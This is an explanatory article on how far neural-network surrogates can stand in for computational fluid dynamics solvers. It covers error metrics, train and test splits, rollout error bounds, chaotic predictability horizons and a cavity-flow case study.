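# Neural surrogates in place of CFD solvers: what tests on unseen flow states show about their reliability

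## How flow solvers and learned surrogates work

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) uses computers to calculate how liquids and gases move, for example air over a wing or blood through an artery. A CFD solver is a program that does this calculation from conservation laws, and a demanding case can take hours or days. A neural surrogate is a neural network trained on a solver's output to predict the same flow much faster. Engineers want to know when a surrogate can replace the solver. Most of the evidence comes from tests on flow states missing from the training data, and how much a test shows depends on which states were missing.

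### The solver loop

A solver does bookkeeping. Mass neither appears nor vanishes, momentum changes only through forces, and energy has to balance too. For a fluid of constant density the first two rules become the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations,

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}\right) = -\nabla p + \mu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0,$$

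where $\mathbf{u}$ is velocity, $p$ pressure, $\rho$ density, $\mu$ viscosity and $\mathbf{f}$ any outside force such as gravity. (An energy equation joins them when heat or compression matters.) The awkward term is $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}$, in which the velocity field carries itself along. It makes the equations nonlinear, and when the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, is high, it produces turbulence.

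Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the air around a car, so engineers divide the space into a mesh of small cells. Most commercial codes then apply the conservation laws to each cell, so that whatever leaves one cell through a face enters its neighbour. If the flow changes in time, the solver uses the state at one instant to compute the state a short time step later, and repeats. Explicit schemes need little computation per step but are stable only when the step is very short, and finer cells require shorter steps. Implicit schemes allow longer steps but have to solve a large system of equations at each one.

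For a flow that settles to a steady state, the solver can skip the history and search for a state $Q$ with $R(Q)=0$, where $R$ collects the imbalances of mass, momentum and energy in all the cells. It starts from a rough guess and iterates until this imbalance, the residual, falls below a tolerance. *CFDBench* (Luo, Chen and Zhang, 2023), a benchmark of four textbook flows, sets the tolerance at $10^{-9}$. On complex geometries, residuals may drop by only about two orders of magnitude, according to NASA's documentation for the Wind-US solver, which defines residuals as the change in the solution per iteration. *ICC and GCC*, a set of slides on convergence criteria, points out that a small residual does not guarantee an answer close to the true solution on the given mesh, and its criteria rely on whether the aerodynamic coefficients have stopped changing.

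Turbulence makes flow solvers slow. According to *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025), the computation needed to resolve every eddy grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, so even the largest supercomputers can't do it for real vehicles. Engineers therefore model part of the turbulence. Reynolds-averaged (RANS) solvers compute only the mean flow and model all the fluctuations. Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the big eddies and models the small ones, which takes far more computation. For a representative LES of a car or an aircraft, Ashton and colleagues assume 500 million cells and 200,000 time steps, or $10^{14}$ cell updates. They estimate that this would take about six and a half hours on one of Nvidia's GB200 processors.

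That much computation is tolerable for one run, but engineers usually need many. Winkler and Stoll (2026), in *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, simulated the thin film of slurry between a silicon wafer and its polishing pad. Each case took about 11 hours, and a process engineer would like to screen many combinations of speed, pressure and slurry. Meyer, Pottier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Surrogate for Direct Time Fluid Dynamics*, intended their surrogate for uses including digital twins, which are models that run alongside a particular machine in service. Control applications, such as suppressing flame instabilities in an aircraft engine, have even stricter time limits because the answer has to arrive before the flow changes.

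A trained surrogate typically produces a prediction in under a second. Winkler and Stoll measured speed-ups of 1,000 to 10,000 times over their own solver. That ratio excludes the time spent generating training data. Their 100 film cases, at 11 hours each, took about 1,100 hours of solver time before training could start.

### Surrogates that step and surrogates that jump

One kind of surrogate copies the solver's loop. In the notation of *Benchmarking Autoregressive Conditional Diffusion Models for Turbulent Flow Simulation* (2023), the solver computes $s^t = f(s^{t-1})$ and the network computes $s^t = f_\theta(s^{t-1})$, where $s^t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\theta$ is the trained weights. To predict further ahead, the user feeds each output back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. The network's steps can be much longer than the solver's. In *Staying on the Attractor*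 (2026), a study of three-dimensional turbulence, one network step covers 31 solver steps. However, small errors build up along the rollout, and a network trained at one step length generally works only at that length.

The other kind jumps straight to the answer. Its inputs are the operating conditions $\Omega$ (inflow speed, viscosity, shape and so on) and a query point,

$$\hat{u}(x,y,t) = f_\theta\big((x,y,t),\,\Omega\big),$$

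and nothing feeds back, so there is no rollout to go wrong. But the training data fix the range of times it can handle. Meyer and colleagues trained such a network on simulations of the swirling wake behind a cylinder, each 2,000 steps long. The error on a new simulation stayed level until about step 1,750 and then climbed. When they retrained on the first 1,000 steps only, a similar climb appeared as the prediction neared step 1,000. They put it down to the lack of training points on the far side of the boundary.

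In much industrial work, the network takes the shape of a car and the boundary conditions and predicts the steady or time-averaged pressure and velocity without stepping through time. It therefore has no rollout error, and its reliability depends mainly on how closely a new car resembles those in the training set.

Several network designs can fill either role:

- A U-Net treats the flow on a regular grid as an image. It shrinks the image through successive layers to capture large structures, then expands it again.
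- A graph network works on the irregular meshes that solvers actually use, with each mesh point updating its values from those of its neighbours. Pressure in an incompressible fluid acts across the whole domain at once, so some designs add coarser meshes to carry information quickly over long distances.
- A Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits the field into waves of different lengths, multiplies them by learned weights and recombines them. It discards the shortest waves to save computing, which Luo and colleagues blame for its trouble with sharp changes.
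- A DeepONet consists of two networks. The "branch" turns the operating conditions into a list of coefficients, the "trunk" turns the query point into a list of basis values, and the prediction is the sum of their products.

Many newer surrogates use transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models. Physics-informed neural networks train on the governing equations instead of on solver output. Ashton and colleagues write that nobody has yet applied them successfully to large problems such as the airflow around a vehicle.

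### Scoring a prediction

The usual score for a flow field is the relative $L_2$ error,

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert_2}{\lVert u \rVert_2},$$

the root of the summed squared errors over all points, divided by the same root for the reference solution $u$. Zero is perfect, and a prediction of no flow anywhere scores 1. Some papers report its square, the normalised mean squared error.

A stepping surrogate's one-step error is the error of a single prediction made from a correct state. Its rollout error is the error after many steps in which the network has received only its own output. A low one-step error does not guarantee a low rollout error. The reliable horizon is the number of rollout steps before the error exceeds a stated tolerance.

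Any average can hide a large local error. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right in 999 cells out of 1,000 but predicts still air in the last one, where the true speed is typical of the whole field. Its relative $L_2$ error is only about 3%. The maximum error, which is the largest error at any point and time, reveals the bad cell, and in a safety calculation that cell may be the only one that matters.

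Average error can also be lower for a prediction that gets the flow wrong. Winkler and Stoll give the example of a velocity that oscillates as $A\sin(\omega t)$ behind a cylinder. A surrogate that flattens the oscillation to zero has a root-mean-square error of $A/\sqrt{2}$. A surrogate with the right amplitude and frequency, but late by a phase $\varphi$, has an error of $\sqrt{2}\,A\,|\sin(\varphi/2)|$. The flat prediction has the lower error once the delay exceeds a sixth of a period, and at half a period the delayed oscillation has twice the error of the flat prediction.

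An error figure also needs a baseline for comparison. The easiest one to compute is persistence, which forecasts that the last known state will not change. If the time step is short, persistence is very accurate, and a one-step error of 1% may mean that the network has learned to copy its input. On Luo and colleagues' lid-driven cavity flow, copying the input gave a normalised squared error of roughly 0.1 (a relative $L_2$ error of around 30%), and a small image-processing network did worse than copying on four of seven versions of the task. Those networks date from 2023 and better ones exist now, but the check still applies and takes almost no computation.

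### What the test data hold back

All these scores come from test data kept out of training. The table ranks the common ways of choosing such data, from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test data | New to the model | Shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random snapshots of one run | Almost nothing, since each test state lies between two training states | The whole history of the flow |
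| The later part of one run (held-out future states) | Later times, though perhaps not new kinds of state | Starting state, geometry, all conditions |
| Runs from new initial conditions | The particular path the flow takes | Geometry, fluid and flow speed |
| New parameters | Flow speed, viscosity or boundary conditions, sometimes a new flow regime | Usually the geometry |
| New geometries | Where the flow separates and how the wake forms | The solver and its settings |
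| Measurements of the real flow | Physics missing from the solver, plus measurement noise | At best the same nominal conditions |

A clean comparison of the weaker splits comes from outside fluid dynamics. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) concerns networks that separate an image into surface colour and lighting, scored in decibels (higher is better). The same network averaged 17.65 dB on random frames, 17.28 dB on later frames of familiar scenes and 16.16 dB on new scenes. Splitting the frames chronologically removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the random-frame score, because characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene. The mesh, Reynolds number and inflow similarly persist through a flow simulation, but it is unknown whether the inflation would be of similar size.

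Data from measured flows can leak in the same way. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (2026) uses recordings of water moving past an aerofoil, cut into windows of 20 past and 20 future frames. The windows in its two subsets do not overlap, but they all come from the same 23 experimental runs, and the paper does not count the split as independent validation. *Staying on the Attractor* meets the stricter standard by dividing whole runs, with eleven for training, two for validation and only three for the final test.

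When a test uses new parameters, it matters whether their values lie inside the training range. *TurtLES* (2026), a benchmark of turbulent wakes, has 320 training runs and 40 test runs with matching distributions of Reynolds number and shape, and it describes this test as interpolation. Meyer and colleagues say the same of their test, a single simulation with an inflow speed between 2 and 2.2. By contrast, *3D Neural Operator-Based Flow Surrogates around 3D geometries* (2025) includes a split that reserves the highest fifth of Reynolds numbers for testing.

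Extrapolation tests vary in difficulty. Winkler and Stoll held out the fastest rotation rates for their slurry film and the highest inflow speeds for their cylinder wake. The film obeys linear equations, so faster rotation mostly rescales a solution already seen in training, whereas a faster inflow raises the Reynolds number and changes how the wake behaves. The table ranks tests by how much the training data leave out, so its order only loosely matches their difficulty. The label "new geometry" also needs caution, because the cavities in *CFDBench* are all rectangles with sides of 1 to 5 cm, and an unseen one differs only in size.

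The last row of the table requires laboratory experiments. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealPDEBench*, seeded a water tunnel with tiny particles, lit a thin sheet of them with a laser and filmed their motion, a technique called particle image velocimetry. They paired these films, and recordings of a burner, with simulations at the same nominal settings. They trained each network twice, once on simulated and once on measured data, and tested both versions on the same measurements. Training on measurements cut the relative $L_2$ error by 9% to 79%, depending on the network and the flow. Some of that gain may come from fitting camera artifacts, which also appear in the test films. *AutoPDEBench* (2026), which reuses the data on vibrating cylinders, attributes their difficulty to measurement noise and to physical effects absent from the simulation.

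### Agreement with the solver and agreement with reality

Every test above the last row of the table compares the surrogate with a reference solution, which is itself a solver's result, so agreement between the two does not show that either matches the real flow. CFD engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether they are the right equations. According to *Validation Assessment*, a guide from the NPARC Alliance, a partnership of NASA and the US Air Force, validation is done by comparing results with experiments. Nobody can validate a whole code, only its use over a range of flows for which experimental data exist. The guide calls use of the code beyond that range "prediction".

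A surrogate that matches held-out solver output has passed neither test in the strict sense. It contains no equations whose solution anyone could verify, and no experiment has entered the comparison. What it inherits is the solver's error plus its own. Ashton and colleagues put this as an inequality. Let $S$ be the true flow, $S_r$ a RANS solver and $S_r^\theta$ a surrogate trained on that solver:

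$$\lVert S - S_r^\theta \rVert \;\le\; \lVert S - S_r \rVert + \lVert S_r - S_r^\theta \rVert .$$

More training data shrink the second term on the right of the inequality but do not change the first. Using an illustrative solver error of 5%, they conclude that no amount of RANS data will bring the surrogate's error below 5%. However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, and the surrogate's error could be lower if the two errors partly cancel. Winkler and Stoll mention that scoring against the solver penalises a surrogate that happens to be more accurate than the solver, but a test on solver output cannot show when this has happened.

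A solver's results depend on its settings as well as its equations. DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++, two popular sets of training data for car aerodynamics, start from the same open-source car. DrivAerML uses time-dependent simulations on 160 million cells with the wheels fixed, while DrivAerNet++ uses steady RANS on 23 million cells with the wheels turning. Their drag values only partly overlap. A network that reproduced either set perfectly would have learned the results of that particular set-up, including how it treats the wheels.

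How much of this error an engineer can accept depends on the task. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation* ranks three uses of CFD by the accuracy they need, from qualitative understanding (the least) to differences between designs to absolute values (the most). Differences need less accuracy than absolute values because an error common to both designs cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. A surrogate used to rank designs can benefit from the same cancellation if its error is similar for both shapes. The errors may well differ if one shape lies near the edge of the training data.

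## Theory: how prediction errors grow and what a test sample can prove

A short calculation limits how much error can build up over a rollout.

### The rollout bound

Let $F$ be the solver's map from one state to the next and $G$ the surrogate's. After $n$ steps from the same start, the reference solution is $u_n$, the rollout is $\hat u_n$ and the error is $E_n = \lVert \hat u_n - u_n \rVert$. Adding and subtracting $G(u_n)$ splits the next error in two:

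$$E_{n+1} \le \lVert G(\hat u_n) - G(u_n) \rVert + \lVert G(u_n) - F(u_n) \rVert \le L\,E_n + e .$$

The first part is the old error, which the surrogate multiplies by at most $L$. The second is the one-step error, at most $e$. Since $E_0 = 0$, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e(1+L)$ after two and $e(1+L+L^2)$ after three. Summing the series gives

$$E_n \le e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

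or simply $ne$ when $L = 1$. For $L$ above 1, the bound reaches a tolerance $\tau$ at

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + \tau(L-1)/e\big)}{\ln L},$$

which, rounded down, is the number of steps that the bound guarantees. The table works this out for a tolerance of 1, with made-up values of $e$ and $L$.

| Amplification per step, $L$ | Guaranteed steps, $e = 0.05$ | Guaranteed steps, $e = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|
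| 0.9 | No limit (error stays below 0.5) | No limit (error stays below 0.25) |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.05 | 14 | 22 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 12 |

Halving the one-step error $e$ doubles the number of guaranteed steps only when $L = 1$. At $L = 1.05$, it raises the number from 14 to 22, and each later halving adds at most about 14 more. When $L$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step, and the total error levels off at $e/(1-L)$.

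This bound assumes the worst case, in which every step makes the largest possible error in the direction that the surrogate amplifies most. Real errors partly cancel, so rollouts usually last longer than the bound guarantees. The bound is also hard to apply, because $e$ and $L$ are maxima over all the states concerned, and a test sample gives only the largest values among the states tried. Splitting the error the other way, by adding and subtracting $F(\hat u_n)$, makes $L$ the solver's amplification. But then $e$ must include the surrogate's errors at states produced by the rollout, which a one-step test on solver data never includes.

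Researchers can still estimate both quantities on sample states. *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models* (Biswas, 2026) compared five network designs of roughly equal size on a double pendulum, a one-dimensional equation with chaotic waves and a two-dimensional forced flow. Two designs compute a change and add it to the current state, as a solver does, while the other three predict the next state directly. The solver-like designs had smaller one-step bias, amplified disturbances less and were more stable over long rollouts. The form of the update affected accuracy and stability more than the number of parameters did.

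### Chaos and the predictability horizon

Low amplification is a virtue only up to a point, because some flows amplify errors themselves. In a chaotic flow, two nearly identical states separate exponentially, as $\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which Mohan, Fitzsimmons and Moser (2017), in *Scaling of Lyapunov Exponents in Homogeneous Isotropic Turbulence*, define as the long-run average growth rate of a tiny disturbance:

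$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\lVert \delta u(t)\rVert}{\lVert \delta u(0)\rVert}.$$

Over a step of length $\Delta t$, a solver for such a flow multiplies small errors on average by $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$, which is greater than 1. A surrogate with $L = 0.9$ everywhere could not be a correct model of turbulence, even though its error bound would be excellent, because its rollouts from different starts would all converge on one another.

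An initial error $\delta_0$ grows to a tolerance $\Delta$ after a time

$$T_p \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

This is the simplest estimate of the predictability horizon, and it applies to any forecasting model. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, making that error ten times smaller adds only $2.3/\lambda$ to the horizon. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) stress in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula holds only while both $\delta_0$ and $\Delta$ are very small.

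In turbulence, the prediction horizon for tiny errors shrinks as the Reynolds number rises. David Ruelle argued in 1979 that the smallest eddies, which move fastest, set the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. Their turnover time is shorter than that of the largest eddies, $T_0$, by a factor of $Re^{1/2}$, so his argument gives $\lambda \approx Re^{1/2}/T_0$. Quadrupling the Reynolds number should then halve the horizon.

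Simulations confirm the trend and suggest that the growth is somewhat steeper. Boffetta and Musacchio (2017), in *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence*, ran pairs of almost identical simulations at four Reynolds numbers between 434 and 8,224 and found an exponent of 0.64 ± 0.05 instead of 0.5. Berera and Ho (2017), in *Chaotic properties of a turbulent isotropic fluid*, found 0.53 ± 0.03. The results of Mohan and colleagues correspond to about 0.63 to 0.67, though they warned that the excess over 0.5 might disappear at much higher Reynolds numbers. Ge, Rolland and Vassilicos (2025), in *Eulerian-Lagrangian scaling of the Lyapunov exponent in homogeneous turbulence*, derived a law equivalent to an exponent of 2/3, which fits their own simulations. In their account, disturbances grow near points where the fluctuating velocity is zero, until passing eddies sweep them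 away. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives a range of 0.53 to 0.66 from simulations, so the exponent is still unsettled.

*Chaos and information in two dimensional turbulence* (2020) found that in two-dimensional flows, the Lyapunov exponent, scaled by the flow's dissipation time, depends only weakly on the Reynolds number. A surrogate that stays accurate as the Reynolds number rises in two dimensions has therefore not been tested against the increase in chaos that it would meet in three.

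Boffetta and Musacchio's measurements can be turned into values of $L$. At a Reynolds number of 434, a tiny error grew by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in roughly a third of a turnover time, and at 8,224 in about a twentieth. For a network whose step covers a hundredth of a turnover time, the average growth per step would be about 1.03 in the first flow and 1.21 in the second, if the network reproduced the flow's own amplification. (Experiments on three-dimensional turbulence have also measured the amplification in trained networks directly.)

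These factors apply only to errors smaller than the velocity of the smallest eddies, which is about $Re^{-1/4}$ of the large-scale velocity. That is roughly a tenth at a Reynolds number of 8,224 and 0.6% at a Reynolds number of $10^9$, a typical value for the atmosphere. Larger errors grow more slowly. In Boffetta and Musacchio's simulations, the energy of the error eventually grew linearly with time, at a rate that did not depend on the Reynolds number. This is why forecasters can predict the weather days ahead even though the smallest eddies in the air turn over in a fraction of a second.

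Slower growth does not mean that better starting data can extend the horizon indefinitely. Valadão and colleagues retell an argument from the meteorologists Douglas Lilly and Edward Lorenz. An error in eddies of one size spoils the next size up in about one turnover time, and eddies half as large turn over in about 0.63 of the time. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies therefore reaches the largest ones after

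$$T_0\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + \dots) \approx 2.7\,T_0 .$$

An error that starts in eddies a quarter of the largest size takes about $2.0\,T_0$ to reach the largest eddies. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the prediction horizon by only $0.7\,T_0$. The argument is rough and gives the horizon only to within a factor of order one, but Lorenz reached the same conclusion in 1969, writing that the interval "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Valadão and colleagues simulated a simplified model of turbulence with one variable for each eddy size, and found that the random motion of molecules was enough to start the error growth.

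A surrogate's one-step error acts like a disturbance to the initial state, except that it recurs at every step. Making the surrogate more accurate keeps it reliable for longer, but with diminishing returns. A useful comparison is a second run of the solver, with the initial state altered by as much as the surrogate's one-step error. The surrogate is unlikely to follow the reference solution for much longer than this second run does.

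### Statistics beyond the horizon

Past the horizon, the prediction and the reference solution resemble two states drawn at random from the attractor. A flat forecast then has a lower average error than a realistic one, as it did for the delayed oscillation behind a cylinder. If the velocity at some point has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared difference between two independent draws is $2\sigma^2$, while a constant forecast of the mean has a mean squared error of only $\sigma^2$. Training a network to minimise error that far ahead therefore encourages it to blur the flow.

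In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) reject mean-squared error as a test for chaotic systems, partly because even a perfect reconstruction soon has large errors if its starting state is slightly uncertain.

If a flow is ergodic, its statistics remain predictable because the time average along almost any long run converges to the same value. A surrogate can then correctly predict the mean drag, or how often the pressure on a panel exceeds some limit, without correctly predicting when the next peak will come. That may be enough to estimate metal fatigue, but a controller that has to counter the next gust needs the actual state. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) applies this idea to training by dividing the space of possible states into cells and matching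 the share of time that the model and the data spend in each. Its tests used two small systems of equations devised by Lorenz, which are far simpler than an engineering flow.

### How much a clean test record proves

Whether the target is a state or a statistic, a test covers a limited number of cases. Suppose an engineer decides in advance what counts as failure, for instance an error above tolerance before step 50, and then sees no failure in $n$ independent trials. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

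$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is 95% after one clean trial, 18% after 15 and 3% after 100. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$, so a bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 clean trials. *Staying on the Attractor* held out three runs, and a test on them cannot bring the bound below 63% even if all three succeed.

The formula requires independent trials, and a hundred consecutive states of one rollout are close to a single trial because they share a starting state, a geometry and a flow speed. If the sixtieth state is accurate, the sixty-first probably is too, and if the rollout has left the attractor, all the later states fail. Counting them as a hundred trials gives a bound of 3%, when the right figure for new runs is near 95%.

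Spacing the states further apart helps to some extent. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, point out that correlations in chaotic systems decay exponentially, so states far enough apart along one run can be treated as nearly independent. The spacing needed may be large, however. If the correlation between states falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 steps, an average over 100 consecutive states is only about as precise as an average over two independent ones. However widely an engineer spaces the states, one run still contains only one geometry and one flow speed.

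The trials also have to come from the same conditions as later use. After a distribution shift, the bound describes only the old conditions. Conformal intervals, which are error bars calibrated on held-out cases, depend on a similar assumption.

### Small test error, wrong long-run statistics

Even a large independent sample can mislead if the test measures only one-step error. Park and colleagues show this with Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, a chaotic system of three equations. They trained networks on 10,000 points along one solution, with a time step of 0.01. In their main example, the average relative error in the learned rates of change was below 5% on 8,000 test points. Yet long runs of that network followed paths unlike those of the Lorenz system, and their long-run averages were wrong.

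The remedy was to train on derivatives as well. The Jacobian $dF$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each input variable changes each output variable, and therefore how the map stretches or shrinks errors. The modified training loss is

$$\lVert G(x) - F(x) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert dG(x) - dF(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The table compares the two kinds of training on the Lorenz system. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the long-run distribution of states would have to shift to match the true one. The other error is the combined error in the system's three Lyapunov exponents.

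| Network | Wasserstein distance, states only | Wasserstein distance, with Jacobians | Lyapunov error, states only | Lyapunov error, with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| With Fourier layers | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The network trained on states alone got the positive exponent roughly right, at about 0.9, but made a large error in the negative exponent, whose true value is about −14.5. The negative exponent describes how strongly the system pulls a stray state back to the attractor. The error may be partly because training points on the attractor carry little information about that pull. This can't be the only reason, because adding points from off the attractor did not correct the statistics.

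Park and colleagues also prove that a learned model will have the right statistics under certain conditions. Their theorem assumes that the true system is uniformly hyperbolic, an idealised form of chaos in which every disturbance splits into growing and shrinking parts. The surrogate must also be close to the solver in both its values and its Jacobian at every step of its own rollout, a much stronger requirement than a low average test error. Under these conditions, a true solution "shadows" the rollout, staying close to it throughout.

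The theorem also assumes that the shadowing solution is typical, with the same long-run averages as almost every other solution. This assumption can fail. On a simple one-dimensional map chosen for its atypical shadowing, networks with accurate Jacobians still had the wrong statistics. But Jacobian training improved the statistics in the experiments even though most of the systems were not uniformly hyperbolic. In a 127-variable version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the chaotic-wave equation that Biswas also used, the best network trained with Jacobians matched more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, while the best network trained on states alone matched two.

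The computation required is the main obstacle to using this on real flows. A state with a million values has a Jacobian with $10^{12}$ entries, and Park and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation. Two later papers pursue the same goal. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses nearby states in the training data to train a network on how small differences evolve, and tests it on noisy data. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) adds second derivatives to the loss. It also gives a simple reason why a network learns so little about chaos from single steps. Over a time step of 0.01, nearby states of the Lorenz system move apart by a factor of only about 1.009, so a network can fit every training pair and still get the instability wrong. The paper's network trained without derivatives reached values around 1,000, although the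 true solution stays within a few tens.

### Outside the training domain

All of this assumes that the flow in use is on the same attractor as the training data. Some systems have several attractors, each with its own basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. For example, the flow over an aerofoil near stall can be either attached or separated at the same angle of attack, depending on how that angle was reached.

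Göring and colleagues prove that training data from one basin of attraction cannot guarantee accurate predictions in another. For a flexible model with no built-in knowledge of the equations, infinitely many versions have zero error in the training basin and an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. More data from the same basin or a different training loss does not help. The theorem concerns different starting states under one set of equations, so it does not directly apply to a new shape or flow speed.

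The proof allows that training could still happen to pick a version that works everywhere, but in their experiments it did not. They trained three kinds of model, 50 times each, on data from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, a simple vibrating system with two resting states. All three kinds failed to reproduce the other basin. They then retrained networks that had already learned both basins on data from only one. The error in the omitted basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the other hardly changed.

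A method that builds its model from a list of candidate terms can usually recover the system in every basin from a single trajectory, provided the list includes all the correct terms. The same method failed on the Duffing oscillator when the cubic term was missing from the list. CFD engineers know the basic equations of their flows, but a surrogate trained only on solver output doesn't use them.

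## Tests on the unseen future of a single simulation

The simplest way to hold out future states is to train on the first part of a simulation and test on the rest. Khanal, Baral and Jeon (2025), in *Comparison of CNN-based deep learning architectures for unsteady CFD acceleration*, did this with a simulation of air in a closed two-dimensional cavity. The left wall is hot (307.75 K), the right wall is cold (288.15 K), and no heat passes through the top or bottom. The air starts at rest at 293 K. It rises beside the hot wall, flows along the top and sinks at the cold wall. The solver, from the open-source package OpenFOAM, used 40,000 cells and time steps of 0.01 s.

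The study used the first 10 seconds, or 1,000 steps. It trained the networks on steps 1 to 800, validated them on steps 801 to 900 and tested them on steps 901 to 1,000. All the networks treat the flow as an image. An autoencoder compresses each state into a short code and builds its output from that code. The U-Net, in two sizes, adds direct links that carry fine detail past the compression. The ConvLSTM-UNet puts a memory layer in front of a U-Net and takes five consecutive states as input instead of one.

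Khanal and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one to predict the next state and one to predict the change, which they added to the current state. They scored predictions by the largest error anywhere on the grid. In the table, the number before each arrow is the maximum one-step error, and the number after it is the maximum error in a rollout over the test steps.

| Network | Predicts | Temperature (K) | Horizontal velocity (m/s) | Vertical velocity (m/s) |
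|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Next state | 5.53 → 8.09 | 0.05 → 0.2 | 0.09 → 0.1 |
| U-Net | Next state | 2.36 → 15.16 | 0.032 → 0.39 | 0.027 → 0.55 |
| Small U-Net | Next state | 1.85 → 13.1 | 0.027 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.5 |
| ConvLSTM-UNet | Next state | 0.44 → 3.61 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.01 → 0.129 |
| Autoencoder | Change | 0.28 → 28.67 | 0.006 → 0.65 | 0.024 → 2.46 |
| U-Net | Change | 0.08 → 21.44 | 0.002 → 0.5 | 0.002 → 0.41 |
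| Small U-Net | Change | 0.079 → 6.67 | 0.001 → 0.16 | 0.002 → 0.26 |
| ConvLSTM-UNet | Change | 0.03 → 4.01 | 0.0007 → 0.048 | 0.0008 → 0.082 |

(The one-step value of 0.53 for the small U-Net is probably a misprint, since it exceeds the error of the whole rollout.)

Predicting the change made the one-step temperature error about 15 to 30 times smaller, but it made the rollout worse for the autoencoder and the larger U-Net. *Predicting Time-Dependent Flow Over Complex Geometries Using Operator Networks* (2025) reports a similar case. A graph network had a lower one-step error than the competing model at every time step, but the graph network's rollout had broken into fragments by step 20 and then diverged.

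Most of the rollout errors in the lower half of the table are close to the one-step error multiplied by the number of steps. For the autoencoder's temperature, 99 steps at 0.28 K give 27.7 K, and the measured error is 28.67 K. For the ConvLSTM-UNet, which predicts 95 steps after its five input states, the same calculation gives 2.9 K for temperature and 0.076 m/s for vertical velocity, compared with measured errors of 4.01 K and 0.082 m/s. These networks behave roughly as if $L = 1$ in the rollout bound, meaning that errors add up with little amplification. The larger U-Net is an exception, with a temperature error nearly three times what addition alone would give.

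Errors in the next-state versions don't accumulate in this way. Those networks produce the whole field anew at every step, and their output cannot leave the range of values used to scale the data, which probably limits how large the errors in a rollout can get.

### Why the horizon is ten steps, or forty

Khanal and colleagues measured how long these errors stayed within tolerances of 0.4 K for temperature and 0.024 m/s for each velocity component. The ConvLSTM-UNet stayed within them for about 10 steps in temperature, 40 in horizontal velocity and 30 in vertical velocity. All three variables were therefore within tolerance for only about 10 steps, or 0.1 s of flow, whereas the hot stream takes about 10 s to cross the cavity. Khanal and colleagues called this unsatisfactory for a network trained on 800 steps, and doubted that image-based networks of this kind could speed up unsteady simulations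 much.

The tolerances are the largest errors a hybrid solver made on the same simulation in *Residual-based physics-informed transfer learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2022), and are not based on what an engineer needs. The temperature tolerance is about 2% of the temperature difference between the walls, which is strict for some purposes and may be too loose for others.

Because the errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, the horizon should grow roughly in proportion to the tolerance. Dividing each tolerance by the matching one-step error gives about 13, 34 and 30 steps, close to the measured 10, 40 and 30. By this estimate, a tolerance of 0.8 K would extend the temperature horizon to between 20 and 27 steps. With a tolerance just above 4 K, the same rollout would stay within tolerance for the whole test. The one-step error of the next-state version of the ConvLSTM-UNet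 can reach 0.44 K, which exceeds the original tolerance at the first step.

Using the maximum error also shortens the horizon. This measure suits the flow, because nearly all the motion is near the walls and a network trained on average error can score well by predicting almost no motion. But an average would give a very different result. If the temperature at the end of the rollout were wrong by 4 K in 1% of the cells and exactly right in the rest, the root-mean-square error would be 0.4 K, the same as the tolerance. This is only an illustration, since Khanal and colleagues don't report average errors, but by that measure the same network's horizon could have been about a hundred steps.

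Another network tested on this simulation appears to do far better. Jeon and colleagues trained it on only three states, at 10, 10.01 and 10.02 s, to predict the change in each cell from that cell and its neighbours. At six probe points, its predictions followed the solver's "quite well" for about 200 steps before diverging. It was also tested on a harder part of the flow, because the hot stream hits the cold wall at around 10 s and the next ten seconds are the most irregular of the run.

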